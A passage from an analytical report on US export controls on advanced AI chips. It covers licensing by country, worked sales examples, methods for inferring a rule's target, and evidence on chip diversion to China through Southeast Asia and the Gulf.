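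An accidental gap is still possible. BIS had not written any UAE wording for paragraph (A) in July, so the November drafters had nothing to carry over. An exporter who wants to ship H100s to the hospital without a license would need to find support in the current wording of § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), and until then should assume that a license is still required.

### Country by country

The table below covers sales of an H100 to a local buyer. The Country Groups come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list as of late August 2026, after the UAE's move. The review policies are those BIS set in October 2023. BIS's summary of the November rule includes no new policy for these countries, so the old policies most likely returned with the license requirement.

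| Country | Country Groups | October 2023 rule | December 2026 | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | A:5 (D:3 and D:4 until July 2026) | License | No license for approved recipients; probably a license for others | Favorable for MGX; otherwise presumption of approval |
| Saudi Arabia | D:3, D:4 | License | License | Presumption of approval |
| Qatar | D:3, D:4 | License | License | Presumption of approval |
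| Kuwait | D:3, D:4 | License | License | Presumption of approval |
| Bahrain | D:3, D:4 | License | License | Presumption of approval |
| Oman | D:3, D:4 | License | License | Presumption of approval |
| Jordan | D:3, D:4 | License | License | Presumption of approval |
| Egypt | D:3, D:4 | License | License | Presumption of approval |
| Israel | A:6; also D:2, D:3, D:4 | No license | No license | None needed |
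| Turkey | A:1 to A:5 | No license | No license | None needed |
| Iraq | D:1 to D:5 | License | License | Presumption of denial |
| Lebanon | D:3, D:4, D:5 | License | License | Presumption of denial |
| Syria | D:3, D:4, D:5; E:1 | License | License | Presumption of denial; separate Syria controls |
| Iran | D:2 to D:5; E:1 | License | License | Presumption of denial; comprehensive embargo |

Seven of these countries, including Saudi Arabia and Egypt, need a license only because they are in group D:4. If one of them left the group, most of its buyers would no longer need a license, unless BIS also listed the country by name, as it did the UAE.

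"No license" for Israel and Turkey assumes an ordinary local buyer, not, for example, a Chinese company's office in Tel Aviv or Istanbul.

Iraq, Lebanon, Syria and Iran are in D:5, along with China, so the headquarters test also covers the foreign offices of companies based there. A bank based in Beirut, for example, needs a license for H100s at its office in Paris. BIS's restriction on large-scale remote access also covers Lebanese and Iraqi customers because their countries are in D:5.

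Under the stated policy, a Lebanese buyer can now face stricter license review than a Chinese one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s January 2026 policy for H200-class chips covers China but no other D:5 country. A hospital in Beirut seeking H200s still faces a presumption of denial, while a hospital in Shanghai may get case-by-case review if its supplier meets the policy's conditions. BIS may review the Beirut application more leniently in practice, but its stated policy doesn't provide for that.

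Three of the four countries also have separate restrictions:

- **Iran.** The United States has a comprehensive embargo on Iran, which covers far more than the goods on the Commerce Control List. BIS's *Part 742* directs exporters to the embargo rules in Part 746 first, and the Treasury Department administers its own embargo as well. Removing Iran from every D group would not open the country to chip sales.
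- **Syria.** BIS still lists Syria in E:1, for countries that support terrorism, and maintains anti-terrorism controls on it. For some goods the government must notify Congress 30 days before it issues a license for Syria or Iran. BIS's *15 CFR Part 740* now includes a license exception called Syria Peace and Prosperity, but an exporter can't assume from the name that it covers AI chips.
- **Iraq.** BIS requires a license for a short list of other goods bound for Iraq, on the same formal ground of regional stability. The list contains no AI chips, so for chips the D groups matter more.

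The table overstates the licensing burden for weaker chips. Exporters may be able to send 3A090.b chips and powerful gaming cards to the D:4 countries under a license exception that BIS introduced in 2023. The exception now has two parts: Notified Advanced Computing, which requires advance notice to BIS, and Advanced Computing Authorized, which does not.

### Three sales

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan has three orders that differ only in the buyer. Each is for 1,000 H100s, to be delivered in January 2027. The foreign direct product rule brings all three orders under US law.

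Core42 wants the chips for a data center it runs in Abu Dhabi. Because Core42 is on the approved list and is both the ultimate consignee and the only end user, the server maker does not need a license. The server maker must still ask what Core42 will do with the chips, because approval does not override the end-use and end-user controls in Part 744. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to continue checking restricted parties, end uses and sanctions, and to keep records.

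Small changes to the order could make a license necessary. If Core42 planned to give 100 of the chips to a state-owned oil company, the sale would have an unapproved end user, because the government's approval does not extend to state-owned companies. A customer that only rents computing time from Core42 is probably not an end user, because BIS has long treated such rentals as a service. If delivery slipped to May 2027, the server maker would have to check whether BIS had renewed Core42's approval.

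The second buyer is a logistics company in Riyadh, owned by Saudi investors. Saudi Arabia is in D:4 and in neither A:5 nor A:6, so the server maker needs a license. The requirement applies to any quantity, and there is no list of approved Saudi buyers. The same order from Humain would also need a license, as would one from Microsoft for a building in Riyadh.

The logistics company should get a presumption of approval, because neither it nor its parent is based in a D:5 country. It would lose that presumption if a Lebanese group bought it, even though the chips would go to the same building. Even with the presumption, the company could wait months and face unpublished security conditions, as Microsoft did in 2024. If it expects to order chips every year, it could instead ask BIS to approve its data center as a validated end user.

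The third buyer is Alibaba's subsidiary in Dubai. The server maker needs a license for this sale because of the headquarters test, regardless of how the November rule affected the requirement for other companies in the UAE. BIS will probably deny the license.

Buying through Core42 would not solve the subsidiary's problem. If Core42 took delivery and passed the servers on, the subsidiary would be an unapproved end user, so the exemption would not cover the original sale. Core42 could rent the subsidiary a few hundred of the chips without a license, but renting it all 1,000 would require one because that would exceed BIS's limit on remote access.

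BIS's rule extending the Entity List to majority-owned affiliates of listed companies was due to come back into force in November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended through January 10, 2027. If a Dubai subsidiary's Chinese parent is on the list, the server maker needs a license to sell it H100s before and after that date. Ordinary office computers would not otherwise need a license, so a delivery to the subsidiary could need one on January 12 but not on January 8.

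## How do analysts infer the target of a restriction, and how far can each method be trusted?

Analysts infer a rule's target from its text and from events around it. In the text, exemptions and review policies are often the most useful evidence because they show whom the drafters were willing to supply. A destination list is weaker evidence, and timing is weaker still. A company filing can be better than any of these if it reports the government's reason.

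A clue supports one target only if we would be less likely to see it in a rule aimed at another. BIS's use of Country Group D:5, for example, would fit a rule aimed at China, Russia or all the embargoed countries, so it can't help a reader choose among them.

### Stated purposes and official statements

An agency's stated purpose is the most direct evidence of a rule's target, but it may be vague. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule refers to "certain foreign actors" and to companies from "countries of concern", without naming China. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) still presents the rule as a restriction on China. That reading is sound, but it depends on knowledge of the AI industry. Chinese companies rent chips abroad to train large AI models, while few companies in Lebanon or Belarus would want to rent 758 H100s.

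Officials' statements are more useful when they are specific. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China. BIS published the matching rule about five weeks later. Trump's general remark that the most advanced chips would stay in the United States was a much worse guide, because BIS had already licensed their export.

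An agency's other actions on the same day can also help identify a restriction's target. On October 17, 2023, BIS announced that it was extending the chip controls to dozens of countries, and it also added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total, to the Entity List (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*). This supports the view that BIS was thinking mainly about China that day, but it doesn't explain why BIS extended the controls to any particular country.

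### Destination lists: the Japanese and Dutch controls

In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment without naming China. Japan began to control 23 more types on July 23. On September 1 the Netherlands extended its license requirement to more of the lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML makes to print circuit patterns on silicon.

Japan's economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the government had no particular country in mind. The Dutch government called its measure country-neutral and applied it to exports anywhere outside the European Union. On paper, the measure treated a machine for TSMC in Taiwan or Intel in the United States the same as one for SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

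Japan's destination list was slightly more informative. Exporters could use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. They needed individual licenses for everywhere else, which included China and well over a hundred other countries.

Analysts concluded that China was the target mainly from evidence outside the texts. The United States had restricted similar exports to China in October 2022 and then pressed both governments to follow. In January 2023 the press reported an agreement among the three governments. China was also by far the largest buyer of chipmaking equipment outside Japan's favored group, and a license requirement has no effect on a country, such as Chad, if nobody there is building a chip factory.

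Later licensing decisions supported the same conclusion. On January 1, 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked the company's license to ship two machine models, affecting a small number of customers in China.

Nishimura's denial deserves little weight. Japan had good reason to avoid provoking China, so its minister would probably have said the same thing whether or not China was the target. US officials often have the opposite incentive, because restricting China is popular in Congress. They may emphasize China when defending a rule that also has other purposes.

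The evidence does not show that China was the only concern. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the government also wanted to avoid strategic dependencies and preserve the country's technological leadership.

### Exemptions and review policies

In December 2024 BIS extended US controls to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment. The law firm Cleary explains that a shipper did not need a US license if its own country had equivalent controls, unless the shipper belonged to a company based in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS apparently didn't mind which government stopped a sale to China, as long as one did. The exemption may also have been a reward for allies that cooperated, an explanation that fits the text equally well.

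The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems from its control on remote access. This suggests that BIS was less worried about Chinese business in general than about advanced AI models, which it links to weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. A reader who looked only at the list of restricted companies would miss this distinction.

A review policy shows which of the buyers covered by a rule worry BIS most, but its strictness is only a rough measure of the rule's target. In the January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies that acquire the chips outside China. If a foreign operator owns the chips and rents them to the same companies, BIS reviews the license application case by case, even though the target is the same.

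A case-by-case review policy is also compatible with almost any result. BIS could approve or refuse nine in ten applications without changing the regulation.

### Technical thresholds

Analysts can infer from a threshold which products the drafters had in mind. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify for the easier review introduced in January 2026, which requires a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

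AMD advertises about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the MI325X, so its TPP is

2,615 × 8 ≈ 20,920

The TPP of AMD's chip is within half a percent of the 21,000 limit. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,830, would have qualified under a much lower limit, so BIS probably chose 21,000 with AMD's chip in mind.

Other thresholds cover a whole class of products. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, with bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Cleary reports that, according to BIS, all such memory then in production exceeded this limit, so the threshold doesn't point to any one manufacturer's product.

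When a threshold identifies a product, the reader still has to find out who buys it. Chip designers also respond to thresholds, so a chip just below a limit may be evidence of the designer's plans rather than the government's. Nvidia's H20 is the best-known example.

### The H20 notice

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the October 2023 rule. The chip performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has a logic die of about 814 square millimeters:

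TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

Under paragraph 3A090.b, the H20 would have needed a license for China if its TPP had reached 2,400 or its density had reached 3.2. It was slightly below both limits.

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license anyway. Nvidia disclosed the notice in a filing six days later. The requirement covered China (including Hong Kong and Macau), the D:5 countries, and companies based in any of them. It applied to the H20 and to any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data), or a combination of the two.

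An exporter therefore needed a license to send an H20 to Lebanon or Belarus as well as to China. But the other evidence points to China alone as the target. Nvidia had made the chip for Chinese customers, and the notice used it as the benchmark for other chips. Nvidia also said the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China. BIS probably included the rest of D:5 because its existing chip rules already treated those countries together.

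Nvidia expected the notice to cost it up to $5.5 billion, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. AMD disclosed a similar restriction on its MI308 chip and expected to lose up to $800 million. These sums confirm that both companies had expected large sales to China, but they don't measure how much the government cared about any particular buyer, since restricting sales to a buyer of 50 chips would barely affect the companies' accounts.

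Nvidia's filing was good evidence because it included a reason, but Nvidia gave none when it disclosed the restriction on some Middle Eastern sales in mid-2023. Companies write these filings to inform investors about financial risks, and they may paraphrase or leave out whatever else the government told them.

### Who gets a license later

Licensing decisions can test an inference an analyst made when the rule came out. If BIS approves chips for a French cloud company in Riyadh but refuses the same chips to a Chinese one there, neither the destination nor the chips can explain the difference.

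But decisions also reflect changes in policy. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would get licenses for the H20, and some licenses followed in August. Officials said they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from those sales. The administration had probably decided to let China buy the chips on certain terms, so the August licenses alone are weak evidence that China was never the target of the April notice.

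Outsiders also see an unrepresentative sample of licensing decisions, because BIS keeps individual applications confidential and companies are more likely to announce approvals than refusals. Some buyers never apply because they expect to be refused. If no company in Belarus ever applied for an H20, the lack of refusals there isn't evidence that BIS would have allowed the sale.

### Why did BIS choose Brazil?

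The November 2026 rule raises a different problem. BIS described Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil together as presenting a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't give the evidence for each country.

There is some public evidence of the risk in Singapore and Malaysia. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Singapore was investigating servers that were exported through its territory to Malaysia and might then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia was also investigating whether companies had reexported chips.

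Brazil's listing is harder to explain. In *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, Queiroz (2026) describes it as preventive and notes that BIS neither identified a Brazilian company involved in diversion nor presented specific evidence of diversion in Brazil.

The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely explanation is a data center project at the port of Pecém, in northeastern Brazil. Developers are building it for TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

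Analysts can test the Pecém theory by checking whether the rule's other controls already cover ByteDance. If ByteDance bought the chips itself, the headquarters test would already require a license. If a Brazilian operator bought the chips and rented them to ByteDance, the new control on remote access could apply, but that control exempts commercial recommender systems, and TikTok depends on one to choose which videos to show. With Brazil listed, the operator's supplier would need a license whatever the chips were for. The theory could therefore explain why BIS listed Brazil when it already had the other controls.

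On the other hand, BIS imposed a requirement on a whole country when it could have dealt with one data center by sending is-informed letters to a few chip companies. Queiroz reports that the rule could affect a public supercomputer project that costs about 1 billion reais and may need thousands of AI chips, though nobody has suggested that Brazil's national scientific computing laboratory was the target.

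BIS may also have expected Chinese customers to look for capacity in Brazil once it became harder to get in Southeast Asia. That would explain a preventive listing, but the same reasoning would apply equally to other countries with growing data center industries. Political pressure is another possibility, since the Trump administration had imposed steep tariffs on Brazil in 2025, but there is no direct evidence that this dispute influenced the chip rule.

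The exemption for US-headquartered companies also leaves the target unclear. An American owner may be less likely to divert chips, so the exemption fits the stated concern. But it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over Brazilian ones, which Queiroz emphasizes. Morrison Foerster notes that the exemption applies only if whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips reports to BIS. According to Queiroz, the reports are monthly and cover the equipment, its computing power and the parties involved.

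The theory about TikTok is a plausible guess for now, but BIS's first licensing decisions could narrow the possibilities. If BIS quickly approved chips for the public supercomputer but held up the Pecém project, the theory would look much stronger.

### Who wrote the November 2026 rule?

Agencies usually present their rules as their own work, but in its press release the Bureau of Industry and Security credited the November rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. It described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" those two bodies.

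If the description is accurate, a reader looking for the target should consider what those two bodies wanted as well as BIS's earlier rules. But according to the Associated Press, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the previous week that the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company. The sentence may have been meant to give the Treasury credit, to distance BIS from the rule, or only to describe how officials had drafted it.

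Other reporting gives the Commerce Department a larger role. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process as saying that the department was completing the rule. Both accounts could be true if other officials wrote the main provisions and BIS fitted them into its regulations. Exporters must follow the text whoever drafted it, so authorship does not affect the rule's reach.

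### Was the rule a response to the Megaspeed inquiry?

Some journalists connected the rule to Megaspeed, which allegedly diverted Nvidia chips to China in violation of US export controls. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the "first policy response" to the controversy surrounding Nvidia.

The inquiry is still open. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) says that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and refers to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". It announces no charges against Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore is also still investigating and that Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

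Officials were working on the rule before the controversy became public in November. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported on the work by late August. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* added that officials might share a draft with industry as soon as September.

| Date | Event |
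|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce Department opens its Megaspeed investigation |
| June 2025 | US and Singaporean officials inspect Megaspeed; Nvidia puts the company on its "no sell" list |
| By late August 2026 | The Information reports that the administration is working on a remote access rule |
| Week before the rule | Megaspeed attracts wide public attention; Bessent criticizes the Commerce Department |
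| November 16, 2026 | BIS files the rule; the two departments issue their joint statement; Trump leaves for Asia to meet China's president, Xi Jinping |

The November publicity therefore can't be why officials began writing the rule. The investigation could have prompted them, because it began in 2024, long before the public heard much about it. Officials may have learned from it how Chinese companies were getting computing power abroad. Other possible reasons include the bill on remote access that the House had already passed.

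The publicity may still have affected when the rule came out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nearly finished rule has a 10% chance of appearing in an ordinary week and a 50% chance in a week when the department is under attack for being slow. The rule's appearance in such a week would then be five times as likely if the criticism hurried it as if the criticism had no effect. That would be fairly good evidence that the criticism affected the timing, but it would be no evidence about why officials wanted the rule.

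Several events also happened at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, diplomacy could have affected the date as much as the Megaspeed news did.

The rule's contents only partly match the allegation. If Megaspeed sent controlled chips to China without a license, it broke rules that already existed. The control on remote access restricts a service that was generally legal. The license requirement for Singapore and Malaysia matches more closely, because it lets BIS examine buyers there before the chips arrive. Morrison Foerster notes that the industry expected some of the changes and not others. Different parts of the rule may have had different causes.

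### Three common errors

**It is a mistake to treat everyone a rule covers as a target.** The Dutch controls covered TSMC, and the H20 notice covered Lebanon, but neither fact shows whom the governments wanted to stop. Readers make this mistake more easily when they confuse a license requirement with a ban. C-Level Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026) said in a subheading that China and the four Southeast Asian countries would also be unable to get the most advanced models. BIS had only added a license requirement for the Southeast Asian countries, with an exemption for American companies.

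The reverse mistake is to describe a rule's reach as if it were limited to the target. Cleary's memo introduces several rules as controls on exports to China and Macau, although many of their provisions cover all of D:5 and some cover the whole world. This is a reasonable description of the target, but an exporter with a customer in Beirut who read only the introduction could miss a license requirement.

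The November control covers data centers in any country if they provide enough computing power to companies headquartered in countries under US arms embargoes. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, made a different error about reach by describing the control as covering data centers located in the embargoed countries. On his reading, it would not apply to an operator in Abu Dhabi with a large Chinese customer.

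**Treating silence as an exemption.** When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule without mentioning the headquarters test, some exporters wondered whether the test had lapsed. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also describes the year of doubt that followed. Tolomia (2026) reports that a spokesperson later told Quartz the requirements had "been in place since 2023".

A new list can cause the same confusion. Lucas (2026), in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*, correctly noted that Brazil was the only Latin American country of the five countries listed. Cuba is not on the list, but exporters still need a license to send AI chips there because it was already covered as a D:5 country. Saudi Arabia is missing for a similar reason.

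Analysts can err by treating a rule's stated purpose as its only one. A clause that the stated purpose can't explain suggests another. The January 2026 rule, for example, requires applicants who want to ship chips to China to certify that US supply is sufficient and that the export won't delay orders from American customers. These conditions have little to do with China's military, so BIS evidently also wanted to protect American buyers during a shortage.

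CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* interprets the AI Diffusion Rule as an attempt to close off China's access to advanced computing, including through other countries. That aim explains the limits on countries that might resell chips, but it explains less well why the rule gave US and allied cloud companies better terms for large data centers than local companies could get. The drafters may have trusted those companies more, but they may also have wanted them to own more of the world's AI infrastructure.

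A rule's stated purpose can be real even if the rule also has another one. Officials from several agencies often support the same rule for different reasons, and the final text may include something for each of them.

### A procedure for reading a new rule

1. **Work out the reach from the regulation itself.** Check the item, destination, end user and end use, and look up any Country Groups in the current table. Then check which older requirements still apply. Press reports and summaries are useful for finding the relevant clauses, but not for deciding whether a sale needs a license.

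2. **Copy down the stated purpose and note which clause it belongs to.** BIS gave one reason for restricting remote access in November 2026 and another for adding the five countries. A reason for one provision may not explain the next.

3. **Write down at least two possible targets or purposes.** For Brazil, these might be a particular Chinese-linked project, a general risk of diversion and political pressure. It is much harder to judge the evidence fairly with only one explanation in mind.

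4. **Compare each explanation with the exemptions and the review policy.** If the rule were aimed at Brazil's government, for example, BIS would have had little reason to exempt American companies but not to single out public projects for stricter treatment. Give more weight to clauses that fit one explanation and are awkward for the others.

5. **Find out who actually wants the product.** Calculate which chips fall just above or below the thresholds, and look for the companies that buy them. A country may be within a rule's reach without having any likely customers.

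6. **Find out when the drafting began.** Look for earlier reports, bills and requests for comment. Keep the question of why officials wrote the rule separate from the question of why they published it that week.

7. **Look for statements by people in a position to know.** A company filing that relays the government's reason is valuable, as is an official's specific description of a planned rule. Ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing if the explanation were false.

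8. **Decide how confident to be, clause by clause, and name the evidence that would change the conclusion.** On the evidence available in early December 2026, it is very likely that the remote access control targets Chinese AI developers. The reason for Brazil's inclusion is much less certain, and licensing decisions on Pecém and the public supercomputer would be the first things to check.

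## Are the Middle East controls aimed at China or at the Gulf states themselves?

BIS extended its chip controls to the Gulf in October 2023 mainly to limit China's access. It stated that purpose, and the review policy and the headquarters test both fit it. Later decisions are harder to explain by concern about China alone. In July 2026 BIS exempted the UAE's government and selected companies from chip licenses, and most of the reasons it gave were about the UAE itself: its help against Iran, its trade and its investments in the United States.

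Officials and analysts have suggested five purposes for the controls, and each would lead us to expect a different kind of rule.

| Purpose | Wording we would expect | Review policy we would expect | Who should get chips easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop diversion to China | Covers the countries smugglers use | Strict for buyers with Chinese links, lenient for others | Buyers who can account for their chips |
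| Keep Chinese companies from using Gulf data centers or learning from Gulf partners | Covers services and ownership as well as shipments | Conditions on customers, staff and suppliers | Operators without Chinese customers or partners |
| Keep the largest AI sites in the United States and close allies | Limits each country's total computing power | Strict for large orders, whoever the buyer is | Small buyers |
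| Contain Iran and missile programs | Covers military users and countries that supply Iran | Strict for armed forces and weapons makers | Civilian buyers and opponents of Iran |
| Bargain for investment and alignment | Leaves officials wide discretion | Slow until someone makes a deal | Governments and companies that offer something in return |

### Smuggling to China

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, gives the same reason for keeping controls on the UAE that BIS gave for imposing them. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, she wrote that the country has a "long history" as a hub for diverting controlled technology to the Middle East and China (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

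The 2023 review policy is roughly what we would expect from officials worried about diversion, since it favored ordinary Gulf buyers and disfavored Chinese ones. The choice of countries fits that concern less well. The best-documented smuggling routes run through Southeast Asia, but BIS required licenses for Saudi Arabia and the UAE and did not add Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand until November 2026.

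*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes American court cases involving several of these routes. Prosecutors in Florida say that a fake property company in Tampa helped send 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In another case, three people allegedly invented buyers in Thailand to order 750 servers for $170 million without a license. One company's compliance checks stopped the order. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of routing $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro itself is not a defendant.

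The research group Epoch AI has tried to estimate the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate blends two calculations:

- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Epoch AI added up the known allegations, discounted them for errors and for chips that may never have reached China, and scaled the result up for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the total, though the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This gave a median of about 530,000.
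- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles, then added an allowance for smuggling that bypasses these sellers. This gave a median of about 700,000.

Two earlier estimates are broadly consistent with this one. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk's estimate is based on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's uses part of the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged the number of Chinese sellers, the error probably affects all three estimates.

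These estimates cover chips arriving in China but don't break the total down by route. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions is more helpful, and totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that, about 252,000, comes from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, which both run through Southeast Asia. The Megaspeed figure is less certain. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possible diversion, but the counts don't show where those chips went, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

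Trade records also suggest that chips reach China through Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could differences in how customs agencies classify goods. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

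### What is known about diversion through the Gulf

Public evidence about the Gulf is much less specific. David Rybicki, a lawyer who handles export cases, told Gerut that controlled technology typically goes first to a country such as Turkey, the UAE or the Maldives and then to Russia or China. He was describing controlled goods in general. If a trader in Dubai forwards microcontrollers to Russia, that is evidence of weak customs checks, but it isn't evidence that anyone is sending H100s by the same route.

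According to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*, the administration ignored warnings from the Commerce Department's career staff when it relaxed the controls in July 2026. The report relies on three former officials who knew of the warnings and two other people. One insider called the UAE by far the main diversion point for sensitive US technology in the Middle East. That compares the UAE only with other countries in the region, such as Kuwait and Oman, and not with countries elsewhere, such as Malaysia.

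Epoch AI doesn't identify a Gulf route in any of the cases it lists, although it doesn't give a route for every case. The known stock of chips in the Gulf was also small for most of this period. The only large delivery reported by November 2025 was Microsoft's, equivalent to about 6,800 H100s in the UAE. If all of those chips had gone to China, they would have made up about 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. Large leaks from the well-known data centers are therefore unlikely to explain much of the smuggling before 2026. Smuggling through small traders and front companies is more plausible and much harder to detect.

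BIS may have been right to worry about smuggling through the Gulf, even though few cases are public. A smuggler who could order servers for a fake buyer in Thailand without a license had little reason to use Riyadh, where the seller would have needed one. The license requirement may therefore have kept smugglers away from the Gulf. But such requirements don't always deter smuggling. Vietnam has been covered since 2023 and is still among the routes C4ADS found.

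Overall, diversion is a good explanation of what BIS was trying to prevent and a poor one of why it picked these countries.

### Chinese customers and partners in the Gulf

A Chinese company can benefit from chips in Abu Dhabi without smuggling them, either by renting them or by learning from an Emirati partner that works with American technology. US officials raised the concern about renting in 2024, when they slowed large shipments to the region. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, attributes the 2023 controls partly to the "deep tech ties" that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had built with Chinese companies.

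If this had been the main purpose in 2023, we would expect the rule to have restricted services as well as shipments. But BIS did not restrict most rentals until November 2026, although it reportedly addressed the concern in 2024 through license conditions for Microsoft.

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, pointed out in August that when BIS removed the licenses through the July exemption, it also ended the limits on Chinese remote access, which had existed only as license conditions. BIS closed much of this gap in November with a new limit on remote access that also applies to G42.

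Officials wrote the general control four months after dropping the license conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a single consistent policy. If they had considered Chinese remote access the main danger in the UAE, they would probably have written the general control first.

### The allegations about G42

G42 is the clearest test of the concern about Chinese partners because it had close links to Chinese companies and then became the main Emirati buyer of US chips.

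The most serious allegation comes from a Financial Times report, summarized in Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. US intelligence agencies reportedly learned in 2022 that Huawei had received G42 technology and that China had used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Two sources said the technology included software for optimizing the missiles' flight. According to the report, it is unclear whether G42 knew that China's military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any laws.

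Warren's letter quotes a second allegation, from The Wall Street Journal, that intercepted communications had shown China wanted to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms. The allegation is about China's intentions and doesn't include any claim that G42 agreed to help or that the effort succeeded.

Middle East Eye includes no reply from G42 to the missile allegation, but the company says more generally that it has since cut its Chinese ties. After the July 2026 rule, Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42's subsidiary Core42, rejected some of the commentary as "inaccurate" and argued that the rule would make AI more secure (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

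The missile report concerns events that US agencies knew about by 2022, before G42 began to cut its Chinese ties. It is therefore weak evidence about what G42 would do with American chips today, but it may help explain why officials were wary of the company in 2023. Still, the license requirement was a blunt way to deal with one company in Abu Dhabi, because it also covered buyers such as a university in Muscat. BIS could instead have put G42 on the Entity List or sent chipmakers a letter about it.

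Licensing in 2025 is consistent with a concern about G42 in particular. The US-UAE agreement that May envisaged up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, 400,000 for American-managed data centers and 100,000 for G42. Middle East Eye, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials were holding up the sales because China might gain access to the technology, and that they were considering whether to sell to G42 directly at all. American companies got the first licenses, but BIS approved exports to G42 soon afterward, and no public finding about its Chinese ties explains the change.

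### Keeping the largest sites at home

Some analysts would object to enormous data centers in the Gulf even if no Chinese company were involved. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argue in *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that the United States, after decades of depending on the region's oil, should not come to depend on it for AI. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes a similar worry in Washington about putting so much computing power in states with "ambivalent ties to the United States".

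The view has support in both parties. In July 2025 Warren and Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, urged the administration to bring back the parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that discouraged American companies from building critical AI infrastructure abroad (Export Compliance Daily, *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

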